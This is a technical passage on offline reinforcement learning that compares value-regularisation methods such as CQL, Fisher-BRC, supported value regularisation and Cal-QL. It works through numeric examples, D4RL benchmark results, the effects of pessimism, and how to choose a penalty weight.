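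Now $\mu$ changes together with the Q-values. With the same targets and $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is smallest when A is worth 10.09, B 11.90 and C 11.15. C is now below B, so a policy that takes the highest-valued action correctly chooses B.

Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* (2021) that the bracketed term equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b, \pi_Q)$ plus a constant, where $\pi_Q$ is the policy proportional to $e^Q$. CQL therefore in effect trains one Q-function both to satisfy the Bellman equation and to imitate the data, as behaviour cloning does.

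Kostrikov and colleagues also show that raising the values of recorded actions has the same effect on the gradient as adding a constant to every reward. In a run that never ends, this constant does not change which policy is best. In Hopper and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode, it rewards staying upright. Some of CQL's success on those tasks may come from this bonus, so they added one to their own method to keep the comparison fair.

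With continuous actions, the sum over actions becomes an integral, which CQL estimates from samples. This estimate is noisy for the 24-dimensional Adroit hand, where a variant that weights actions by the previous policy trained more stably. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty's weight is usually either fixed, often between 1 and 10, or adjusted automatically to the gap between the values of sampled and recorded actions. CQL is still used, for example as the backbone of *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for moving from offline to online training.

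### Fisher-BRC

Kostrikov and colleagues avoid the integral by building the behaviour policy into the critic. Their method, Fisher-BRC, writes

$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi_b(a\mid s) + O(s,a),$$

where a cloned mixture of Gaussians supplies the first term and a network learns the offset $O$. The log density falls away from the data, so $Q$ falls too unless the offset rises to compensate. To limit this, the critic's loss includes a penalty on the squared slope of the offset with respect to the action, evaluated at the policy's actions. If the offset is the same for every action, the policy proportional to $e^Q$ simply copies the data.

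The slope penalty is the Fisher divergence between that policy and the behaviour policy, which compares the slopes of their log densities. Normalising constants don't affect these slopes, so the learner never has to compute them. The Bellman target has no value penalty, and the sum of the two terms estimates ordinary reward. A strong slope penalty can distort this estimate.

Over fifteen D4RL locomotion datasets, Fisher-BRC averages 68.1, against 57.7 for the researchers' own version of CQL. Nearly half of that lead comes from the medium Hopper data, where Fisher-BRC scores 99.4 and CQL scores 30.5. Fisher-BRC took 7.6 hours to train, including the behaviour model, while CQL took 16.3. Without the slope penalty, Fisher-BRC's performance collapsed on most of the tasks in the ablation. Making the penalty ten times larger improved results on expert data but worsened them on medium data.

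Kostrikov and colleagues also report a one-decision test in which the data cover only the middle quarter of the action range and the best recorded actions lie at the edges of that quarter. Depending on its weight, a KL policy penalty favoured either the centre of the data or actions well outside the data. Fisher-BRC favoured the edges at all three weights they tried. They chose a behaviour model whose shape matched the reward, which may have helped. The test also has no next state, so it cannot show how well a regularised target works.

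### Supported value regularisation

CQL lowers an action's value when the policy chooses it more often than it appears in the data, so it can also lower the values of good recorded actions. In the earlier state, the better action is worth 12 and has a behaviour probability of 5%, while an ordinary action is worth 10. If $\mu$ is the policy and the policy always takes the better action, CQL lowers that action's value by $19\alpha$ and raises the ordinary action's value by $\alpha$. The ordinary action then has the higher value whenever the weight $\alpha$ is above 0.1.

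Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make this objection to CQL in *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They also drop the assumption that the policy takes only supported actions. Without it, CQL's exact update sends the value of an unsupported action to minus infinity if the policy takes that action, and leaves the value unchanged otherwise.

Their method uses ordinary targets for supported actions and moves all others towards $Q_{\min}$, the lowest possible return. To do this without classifying actions, it uses the identity

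$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim u}[f(a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\left[\frac{u(a)}{\pi_b(a)}f(a)\right] = \sum_{a:\,\pi_b(a)=0} u(a)f(a),$$

where $u$ is a distribution that covers every action. The second average includes only supported actions, so subtracting it leaves only the unsupported ones. With $f = (Q - Q_{\min})^2$, minimising the difference lowers their values and has no effect on the rest.

Mao and colleagues prove that, with a table of values and exact updates, the evaluation step is a contraction. Supported actions get their correct values under the current policy, and repeated updates improve the policy until it is the best one within the support. The guarantee has the same weakness as a strict support constraint, since a single record of C is enough for C to count as supported, and its value is then not lowered.

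The practical version needs a behaviour model, but only at recorded actions. The model's errors at those actions can still reverse the penalty. At the larger peak of the two-peaked example from *BRAC+*, the cloned Gaussian's density is about a third of the true density. This makes the subtracted term about three times too large, so the loss raises the values of well-supported actions. Mao and colleagues used a single Gaussian and found that replacing it with a VAE gave only marginal gains, so these errors may matter little on their benchmarks.

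In a small maze with some rightward moves missing from the data, the method found the best policy within the support, while CQL failed to converge. Across fifteen D4RL locomotion datasets, it averaged 80.0, compared with 67.3 for CQL. Its advantage was largest when mostly random data contained a little expert data. With 20% expert data, CQL's scores dropped sharply, but the method still did well in Hopper and Walker2d. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already found that CQL gets worse as the share of random data grows.

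*Beyond Penalization* (2026) lowers the values of only some unseen actions. It trains diffusion models of the behaviour policy and of the recorded states, and treats an action as unseen if the behaviour model reconstructs it badly. It then predicts where the action would lead, suppressing it if the outcome looks harmful and encouraging it if the outcome looks promising. This could recover good actions that the data lack, but predicting the outcome of an unseen action also requires extrapolating beyond the data.

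### Scaled-penalty offline learning

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *SpOiLer*, add the log behaviour density of the current action to the Bellman target. Leaving out an extra entropy bonus, the update is

$$Q(s,a) = r + \alpha\log\pi_b(a\mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big].$$

Now define $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi_b(a\mid s)$ and substitute:

$$Q'(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q'(s',a') - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid s')}{\pi_b(a'\mid s')}\right].$$

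This is the regularised target with a KL penalty. The policy objectives also match, because maximising $Q$ plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy is the same as maximising $Q'$ minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence. In its exact form, the method is therefore BRAC's KL version, except that the penalty for each action is in the action's own Q-value instead of the preceding target.

This equivalence does not hold for the practical algorithm. A log density can be very negative, or positive if the recorded actions lie close together. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt therefore subtract the log density of the recorded action and clip the result to between −1 and 0. With their settings, the penalty is at most 0.09 and is zero for the recorded action.

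The practical algorithm also penalises ten actions drawn from the policy. The data contain no reward or next state for these actions, so the target is the Q-networks' own average estimate minus the penalty. In the tabular case, repeating this update would keep lowering the value of an unlikely action without reaching a fixed point. The algorithm therefore works more like CQL than like a method that regularises target values.

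On twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, the method averaged 78.7, between CQL's 74.5 and IQL's 83.9. The competing scores came from earlier papers. It did best on Adroit's pen task with human demonstrations, scoring 93.0 (with a standard deviation of 16 over four runs) compared with IQL's 71.5.

### A link to one-step learning

Unlike the one-step methods described earlier, CQL keeps evaluating its policy as it changes. *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues, 2023) proves that a method resembling CQL nevertheless learns the same policy as a one-step method with a KL policy penalty.

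The proof assumes a table of values, positive rewards, exact targets and a critic that has converged. It also replaces CQL's squared error with a cross-entropy loss on $Q/(Q+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The added term lowers $\log(Q+1)$ for the policy's actions and raises it for recorded ones, with a coefficient of exactly 1. Minimising this loss gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a)\,\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

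The next target averages $Q(s',a')$ over the policy's actions. The factor $\pi_b/\pi$ turns this into an average over the behaviour policy's actions, so bootstrapping evaluates the behaviour policy whatever $\pi$ is. The critic converges to $Q^{\pi_b}\pi_b/\pi$. The policy maximises the average logarithm of this, which is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_b).$$

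This is the one-step objective, and its best policy is proportional to $\pi_b Q^{\pi_b}$. If the behaviour policy's Q-values in the three-action example are 10, 12 and 2, the best policy takes A 66% of the time and B 34%, which is only a small change from the data.

In three small gridworld settings that satisfied the assumptions, the two methods' action probabilities were almost identical. Eysenbach and colleagues then tested ordinary CQL in a gridworld where one-step learning moves in the wrong direction in three cells. CQL made the same mistakes with a coefficient of 10 but behaved like Q-learning with a coefficient of 0.1. In most of 100 random variants, the two methods agreed more often than chance in the states where CQL's action was suboptimal.

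They also ran one-step learning and CQL on four D4RL datasets. One-step learning underestimated its policy's return on all four, while CQL overestimated its policy's return on two. They suggest that the coefficients that perform well may be too small for CQL's lower bound to hold, or that the bound may hold only at convergence. CQL's actions also moved closer to the recorded ones on all four datasets, but later began to move away on the medium-replay data.

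Eysenbach and colleagues caution that practical versions of the two approaches do not always behave alike. In the earlier comparison, for instance, CQL scored far higher than Onestep RL on AntMaze. The theorem extends to weaker regularisation only if the one-step method is changed to use targets that mix the learned and behaviour policies. Their analysis excludes KL control, so it does not show that a learner with a regularised target reduces to a one-step method.

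## When value estimates are too low

A low value estimate does no harm by itself, but it matters when it changes the order of the actions. Suppose the true values of A, B and C in the three-action example are 10, 12 and 2, and a learner estimates them as −20, −18 and −28. Every estimate is 30 too low, but the agent still correctly takes B. The KL-regularised policy also stays the same, because it depends on the Q-values only through their differences. If the learner instead gets A and C right but estimates B as 9, the error is only 3, but the agent now prefers A, which is worth 2 less than B.

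In some algorithms, even a uniform shift in the Q-values affects the policy. ReBRAC-v2, by Tarasov and Katzschmann, divides the Q-values in the policy's objective by their average absolute size. If the true values average 100 and the learned ones average −1,000, differences between actions get a tenth of the weight they should have relative to the cloning terms, which has the same effect as making the policy penalty ten times as strong.

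If episodes can end, subtracting the same amount at every step lowers the value of long episodes more than short ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 10 over an endless run, and an agent whose episode ends when it falls can avoid nearly all of that penalty by falling immediately.

### Penalties that outgrow the reward

Wu and colleagues' value penalty adds up over every future step, while a distant reward shrinks with discounting. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 after 100 steps and has a KL divergence of 0.01 from the behaviour policy at each step. This departure is small, about the same as taking an action 57% of the time when the data contain it 50% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward is worth 0.366 at the start. With $\alpha = 1$, the discounted penalties total 0.634, so the policy's penalised value is −0.268, lower than the 0 for a behaviour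 policy that never earns anything.

The table shows how large the divergence per step can be, at $\alpha = 1$, before the penalties cancel the reward. The longer distances roughly match those of the longest mazes in D4RL and OGBench.

| Steps to the goal | $\gamma$ | Value of the reward at the start | Divergence per step that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.366 | 0.0058 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.018 | 0.00018 |
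| 400 | 0.999 | 0.670 | 0.0020 |
| 3,000 | 0.999 | 0.050 | 0.00005 |

Lowering $\alpha$ raises the limit in proportion but also weakens the protection against overestimates. ReBRAC gives the two penalties separate weights, so the value penalty can be weak while the policy penalty is strong.

Another remedy is a higher discount factor. At 400 steps, raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the limit elevenfold. Tarasov and colleagues made this change for ReBRAC on AntMaze, and without it the average score fell from 75.3 to 21.0. The value penalty can explain little of that drop, since removing the penalty changed the AntMaze average by only about 3 points. The higher discount factor probably helped mainly by giving the reward at the goal more influence on values far away. It did not help TD3+BC, which scored 18.5 without the change and 17.5 with it.

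### Data full of mistakes

A behaviour penalty also favours mistakes in the data. Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues argue in *Keep Doing What Worked* (2020) that consistent but irrelevant behaviour is more damaging than random noise, because a model of the data learns it as a pattern. For example, if a robot's records come from several tasks, many recorded actions work against the current task.

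One remedy is to change the reference policy by training a model of the data, called a prior, and limiting the learned policy's KL divergence from it. A plain prior is trained to imitate every recorded action, while an advantage-weighted prior is trained to imitate an action only if what followed it was at least as good as the current policy would have done. The learner checks this by adding the recorded rewards over a short stretch of the trajectory to the estimated value of the state at the end, then comparing the total with the estimated value of the state at the start. As the policy improves, fewer actions pass the test.

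In the earlier state, the ordinary action is worth 10, and the better one, which appears 5% of the time, is worth 12. Once the current policy is worth more than 10, the ordinary action fails the test, leaving only the better action in the prior. For a policy that always takes the better action, the KL divergence from the prior then falls from 3.0 to zero.

Siegel and colleagues tested both priors on four simulated control tasks, using stored experience from five training runs per task. On Hopper, some runs had settled on an inferior way of jumping, and only the advantage-weighted prior led to success. They then trained a simulated robot arm on data from seven tasks, from reaching for a block to stacking one on another. Learning with the plain prior worked better than learning without a prior, and the advantage-weighted prior worked better still. On a real arm, the original training had taken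 over 200 hours. Offline learning with the advantage-weighted prior recovered similar performance on all seven tasks in under 12 hours, but the researchers tried no other method on the real arm because each evaluation took substantial resources.

Siegel and colleagues constrain only the policy and leave the Bellman target unpenalised. Their prior could also replace $\pi_b$ in a regularised target. The earlier lower bound on the regularised value would then hold relative to the prior's value, which is a stronger guarantee if the prior is better than the behaviour policy.

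A more direct approach is to discard the bad data. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep only the episodes whose average reward is above the dataset mean, then run an ordinary offline method on them. They report improvements on locomotion tasks, which give a reward at every step.

The filter could do harm where the reward comes only at the goal. In the earlier example with the junction J, it would delete the nine runs from S to the dead end because they earn nothing. Those runs contain the only records of the step from S to J, so the learner would take the exit worth 0.3, although going through J is worth 0.9.

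Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, keep all the data for training values but vary the policy constraint in two ways. They apply it only to good recorded actions, and they let its strength depend on the state. A network $\beta(s)$ supplies the strength. In the version based on TD3+BC, the network is trained to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(n^2\delta^2 - (a - \pi(s))^2)\,\beta(s)\big],$$

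where $a$ is the recorded action, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $n$ grows during training. With $n = 2$, the coefficient falls in states where the policy is within 0.2 of the recorded action and rises where it is further away.

Chen and colleagues take the good actions from high-return trajectories when these cover most of the dataset. Otherwise, they first train an IQL critic and select the actions with a positive advantage. Using only high-return trajectories caused large drops in performance on widely spread data, because the policy had no constraint in the remaining states. They also tried constraining the policy only on the better data while training on the full dataset, but the results were unsatisfactory.

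Luo and colleagues' changes raised TD3+BC's average over twelve locomotion datasets from 83.4 to 93.1, and CQL's from 85.9 to 94.9. On six AntMaze datasets, TD3+BC's average rose from 22.0 to 46.0 and CQL's from 49.0 to 67.8, though part of CQL's gain may come from a cloning term they also added to its policy update on those datasets. For TD3+BC, the average on the three "medium" datasets rose from 63.1 to 82.0, while on the three expert datasets it stayed at about 105. This fits the explanation, since expert data contain few mistakes to preserve.

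*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that imitation limits how well a policy can perform. In its test problem, an action's value is minus its squared distance from $(0,0)$, so the best action is $(0,0)$, but the recorded actions centre on $(2,2)$. If value and imitation have equal weight, the combined objective is highest at $(1,1)$, even with a perfect critic.

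The method replaces a recorded action in the cloning term with one from a slowly updated copy of the policy when the copy's action is better aligned with the direction in which the Q-value rises. Because the new action may be absent from the data, its weight falls as its Q-value moves away from the average for the state. With the method's middle setting and the learned values in the three-action example, an action valued at 40 would get a weight of about $10^{-20}$, and one valued at 12 would get 0.12. The weighting therefore also discourages moderate improvements.

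Replacing recorded actions raised TD3+BC's average over nine locomotion datasets from 75.3 to 87.7. Dropping the recorded actions that pointed away from higher values, without replacing them, gave 78.7, and replacement without the safeguard gave 74.3. Hopper accounts for 86% of the total gain, and the score on hopper-medium rose from 59.3 to 101.8. ReBRAC had already scored 102.0 on that dataset while imitating every recorded action, so imitation in general does not limit the score to TD3+BC's 59.3.

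### Good actions missing from the data

A method that pushes all unseen actions towards very low values will rank a good action that is absent from the data below mediocre recorded ones. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such penalties can spread through the network to nearby recorded actions, and that bootstrapping then carries the low values to earlier states.

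Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) propose a milder penalty in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They train the value of an unseen action towards a number just below the highest value of any supported action in the same state. If C were outside the support in the three-action example, its learned value would fall from 40 to just under 12. The maximum in the target would then be 12, and the target for the previous action would be the correct 10.8.

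If C were really worth 20, its estimate would still be just under 12. The method cannot identify C as the best action, but it keeps C's estimate close to the highest, so a little online experience could correct it. The practical version needs a generative model to decide which actions count as supported, so it inherits that model's errors.

Dong and colleagues use the behaviour policy's Q-values as a reference. They train a separate critic for $Q^{\pi_b}$ and add a correction to the ordinary target $y$:

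$$y_{\text{new}}(s,a) = y(s,a) + \eta\,\big(Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) - Q(s,a)\big).$$

The correction raises estimates that are below the behaviour policy's value and lowers those above it. If $y$ stays fixed, the updates settle at

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{y(s,a) + \eta\,Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)}{1+\eta},$$

so at the recommended $\eta = 0.35$, the result is about 74% ordinary target and 26% behaviour value. In the three-action example, the behaviour policy's value for the preceding action is 9.53. The inflated target of 36 would give an estimate of 29.1, and a target that was too low at 5 would give 6.2. The correct target of 10.8 would give 10.5, because the correction also pulls accurate estimates towards the behaviour policy.

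The convergence proof requires $\gamma + \eta$ to be below 1, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ the sum is 1.34, and the proof's update can diverge. In the earlier two-state problem, where "push" and "return" alternate and $\gamma$ is 0.9, errors of $+1$ in one state and $-1$ in the other grow by a quarter with every full update. Small steps avoid this, and the practical algorithm uses slowly changing target networks, so the flaw in the proof need not affect training. Solving for $Q(s,a)$ before each update would also restore the guarantee, with a contraction factor of $0.99/1.35 = 0.73$.

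On two Walker2d datasets, the error in the learned values was large without the correction, fell as $\eta$ increased, and grew again when $\eta$ was too large. Dong and colleagues attribute the error without the correction to overestimation and the error at large $\eta$ to underestimation. The experiment therefore shows that the correction reduces values that were too high, but gives little evidence that it corrects values that were too low. The correction applies only to recorded state-action pairs, so it can raise the value of an unseen action only through the network's generalisation.

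Their full method averages 62.9 on AntMaze, ahead of all nine methods they compare it with. However, they report 27.2 for IQL, while Kostrikov and colleagues reported 63.0, so the size of the lead is doubtful.

### The lowest of several critics

Many methods train several critics and use the lowest estimate in the target. If the critics are unbiased and their errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of two estimates is too low by $0.56\sigma$ on average, and the lowest of four by $1.03\sigma$. Bootstrapping accumulates this bias in the same way as a penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and four critics, the accumulated bias over an infinite horizon is about $102\sigma$.

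If $\sigma$ is the same everywhere and runs never end, the bias lowers all values equally. But critics usually disagree more where data are scarce. Suppose a reward of 1 is 100 steps away along a rarely recorded route where $\sigma$ is 0.01. The bias lowers the route's value from 0.37 to −0.28. If staying in a well-recorded area earns nothing and has a $\sigma$ of 0.001, its value falls only to −0.10, so the agent stays.

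ReBRAC-v2 averages its four critics in the target. When Tarasov and Katzschmann used the minimum instead and changed nothing else, the average score on the six development tasks fell from 63.7 to 4.2. But their wider search found competitive runs that used the minimum with different values for other settings, so the drop shows only that the two rules are not interchangeable in this configuration.

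ReBRAC-v2 still uses the minimum when it trains the policy and when it selects an action to execute. This discourages actions on which the critics disagree without adding the minimum's bias to the target. A policy penalty differs from a value penalty in the same way.

Pessimistic targets have worked well on locomotion tasks. Wu and colleagues found that a single critic sometimes failed, for example on Walker2d. With two critics, using the lower estimate alone usually worked slightly better than weighting the lower estimate 75% and the higher one 25%, except on Hopper.

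Tarasov and colleagues describe a more extreme method, SAC-N, which beat all earlier methods on D4RL's locomotion tasks but needed as many as 500 critics on Hopper. Neither SAC-N nor a successor with at most 50 critics could solve AntMaze. AntMaze gives a single reward, at the goal, which an accumulated bias is more likely to hide.

### Moving from offline to online training

A uniform underestimate can become harmful when an agent starts to collect new data. Suppose an episode ends after one more decision, and the agent can take a good action worth 10 or a worse one worth 6. Offline training has estimated their values at −50 and −54, which ranks them correctly. If the agent tries the worse action and learns its value of 6, that action appears far better than the good one. The agent will keep choosing the worse action until it happens to try the good one.

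Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) identify this problem and propose *Cal-QL*, a modification of CQL that calibrates the values. This means keeping the learned value of the policy at least as high as the true value of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy. In CQL's extra loss term, Cal-QL replaces the value of the policy's action with the larger of that value and an estimate of the reference policy's value, so the term stops lowering a value once it reaches that estimate.

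If the behaviour policy in the example takes both actions equally often, its value is 8. Calibration keeps the good action's estimated value at 8 or above, so learning that the other action is worth 6 no longer changes the agent's choice. The agent could still temporarily prefer an alternative worth 9.

With exact values, a KL-regularised target satisfies this condition. Its optimal state value is never below the behaviour policy's value, as shown earlier, and the policy's average Q-value is higher still because the Q-value excludes the penalty in the current state. But estimation errors can violate the condition, as in the Ant task from *FOCAL*, where the values converged to very large negative numbers. ReBRAC's squared distance can also violate it, since it lowers the value of states where the recorded actions vary.

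Tarasov and colleagues compared several methods before and after online training. The table gives average scores over six AntMaze datasets and four Adroit datasets.

| Method | AntMaze before | AntMaze after | Adroit before | Adroit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 46.4 | 54.8 | 22.1 | 31.3 |
| IQL | 56.3 | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.0 |
| Cal-QL | 53.0 | 97.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| ReBRAC | 75.7 | 85.2 | 24.0 | 100.1 |

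Cal-QL had the highest final score on AntMaze. During online training, it failed in 7% of episodes on average, compared with 11% for plain CQL and 24% for IQL. The small difference from CQL suggests that calibration explains only part of Cal-QL's success on AntMaze. On Adroit, Cal-QL learned almost nothing offline and did not improve online, so there was no good offline policy to preserve.

For online training, the researchers switched off ReBRAC's value penalty and gradually halved its policy penalty. They did no tuning for this stage and did not test a version that kept the value penalty, so the effect of switching it off is unknown. ReBRAC's score fell from 47.0 to 39.5 on one of the large mazes. TD3+BC, which never had a value penalty, fell from 21.5 to 0.1 on the same maze, so a policy can get worse online for reasons other than losing that penalty.

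Luo and colleagues carry their state-dependent coefficients into online training and reduce them linearly to zero. Over 250,000 online steps, their version of CQL gained 11.6 points per locomotion dataset, while plain CQL gained 3.2. On AntMaze, their version gained less than plain CQL (14.6 points versus 18.6) and finished higher only because it started higher. The locomotion result does not separate the effect of adaptive coefficients from that of reducing the penalty over time.

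### The case for low estimates

Pessimism has benefits despite its failures. As shown earlier, an uncertainty penalty can succeed on data where a KL penalty alone fails.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found a further benefit in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. On many benchmark datasets, offline methods learned good and safe policies even when the researchers replaced every reward with zero or with the negative of the true reward. Online methods are usually very sensitive to such changes.

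Pessimism may help an agent learn good behaviour even from incorrect rewards, because it favours staying within the data over the long term. If an action might lead to a state that is not in the data, a pessimistic learner gives it a low value whatever the rewards are. The agent then prefers the recorded behaviour that it can continue for longest. In Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so the longer runs in the data tend to be the better ones.

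A KL-regularised target has a simpler form of this robustness. If every reward is zero, the best policy is the behaviour policy, which performs well if the data come from an expert.

This robustness can be useful when designers do not trust their reward function. It also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because a method can score well without having learned which actions earn more reward. The robustness also depends on the data. If the longest recorded runs are those in which a robot stands still, the same preference keeps it standing still.

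### Choosing the penalty weight without trials

The right penalty weight depends on errors that the learner cannot detect. An obvious way to choose it is to train with several weights and keep the policy with the highest learned value. The next table shows the results in the three-action example when the learned value of C is wrong and when it is right. "Earned" is the policy's true average value in $s'$.

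| $\alpha$ | Learned value, C at 40 | Earned | Learned value, C at 2 | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.19 | 2.00 | 10.83 | 11.08 |
| 5 | 12.19 | 8.50 | 10.69 | 10.78 |
| 10 | 10.82 | 10.53 | 10.64 | 10.68 |
| ∞ (limit) | 10.63 | 10.59 | 10.59 | 10.59 |

The smallest weight gives the highest learned value in both cases. It gives the worst policy when the value of C is overestimated and the best policy when that value is correct.

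The experiments of Wu and colleagues support this, since the learned Q-values were a poor guide to performance. In preliminary tests on smaller datasets, the researchers also had trouble finding settings that worked consistently across seeds.

Off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from recorded data, is an alternative. In 2019, Wu and colleagues considered it unreliable for complex continuous tasks, but they noted that choosing a weight requires only ranking the policies, not accurately estimating each return.

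Most published work avoids the problem by using the simulator. Tarasov and Katzschmann, for example, used it to choose among 16 pairs of policy penalty weights for ReBRAC-v2.

Tarasov and colleagues estimated how much such trials help by calculating the expected score of the best policy a user would find after trying only a few randomly chosen settings.

| Tasks | IQL, one trial | ReBRAC, one trial | IQL, ten trials | ReBRAC, ten trials |
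|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 65.0 | 62.0 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| AntMaze | 29.8 | 67.9 | 53.2 | 79.9 |
| Adroit | 53.1 | 44.1 | 54.1 | 58.6 |

With ten trials, ReBRAC does better than IQL on locomotion, Adroit and AntMaze. With one trial, IQL does better on locomotion and Adroit, but ReBRAC keeps a large lead on AntMaze. A method's best score can therefore mislead someone who cannot test several policies.

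When trials are impossible, the quality of the recorded behaviour can help decide how strong the penalty should be. In the three-action example, a policy learned with too strong a penalty loses at most 1.41, the difference between always taking B and copying the behaviour policy. With too weak a penalty, it can lose 10, the difference between B and C. A strong penalty is therefore safer when the data come from competent people. If the behaviour policy had taken C in most visits to $s'$, copying it would have lost almost as much as trusting a bad estimate.
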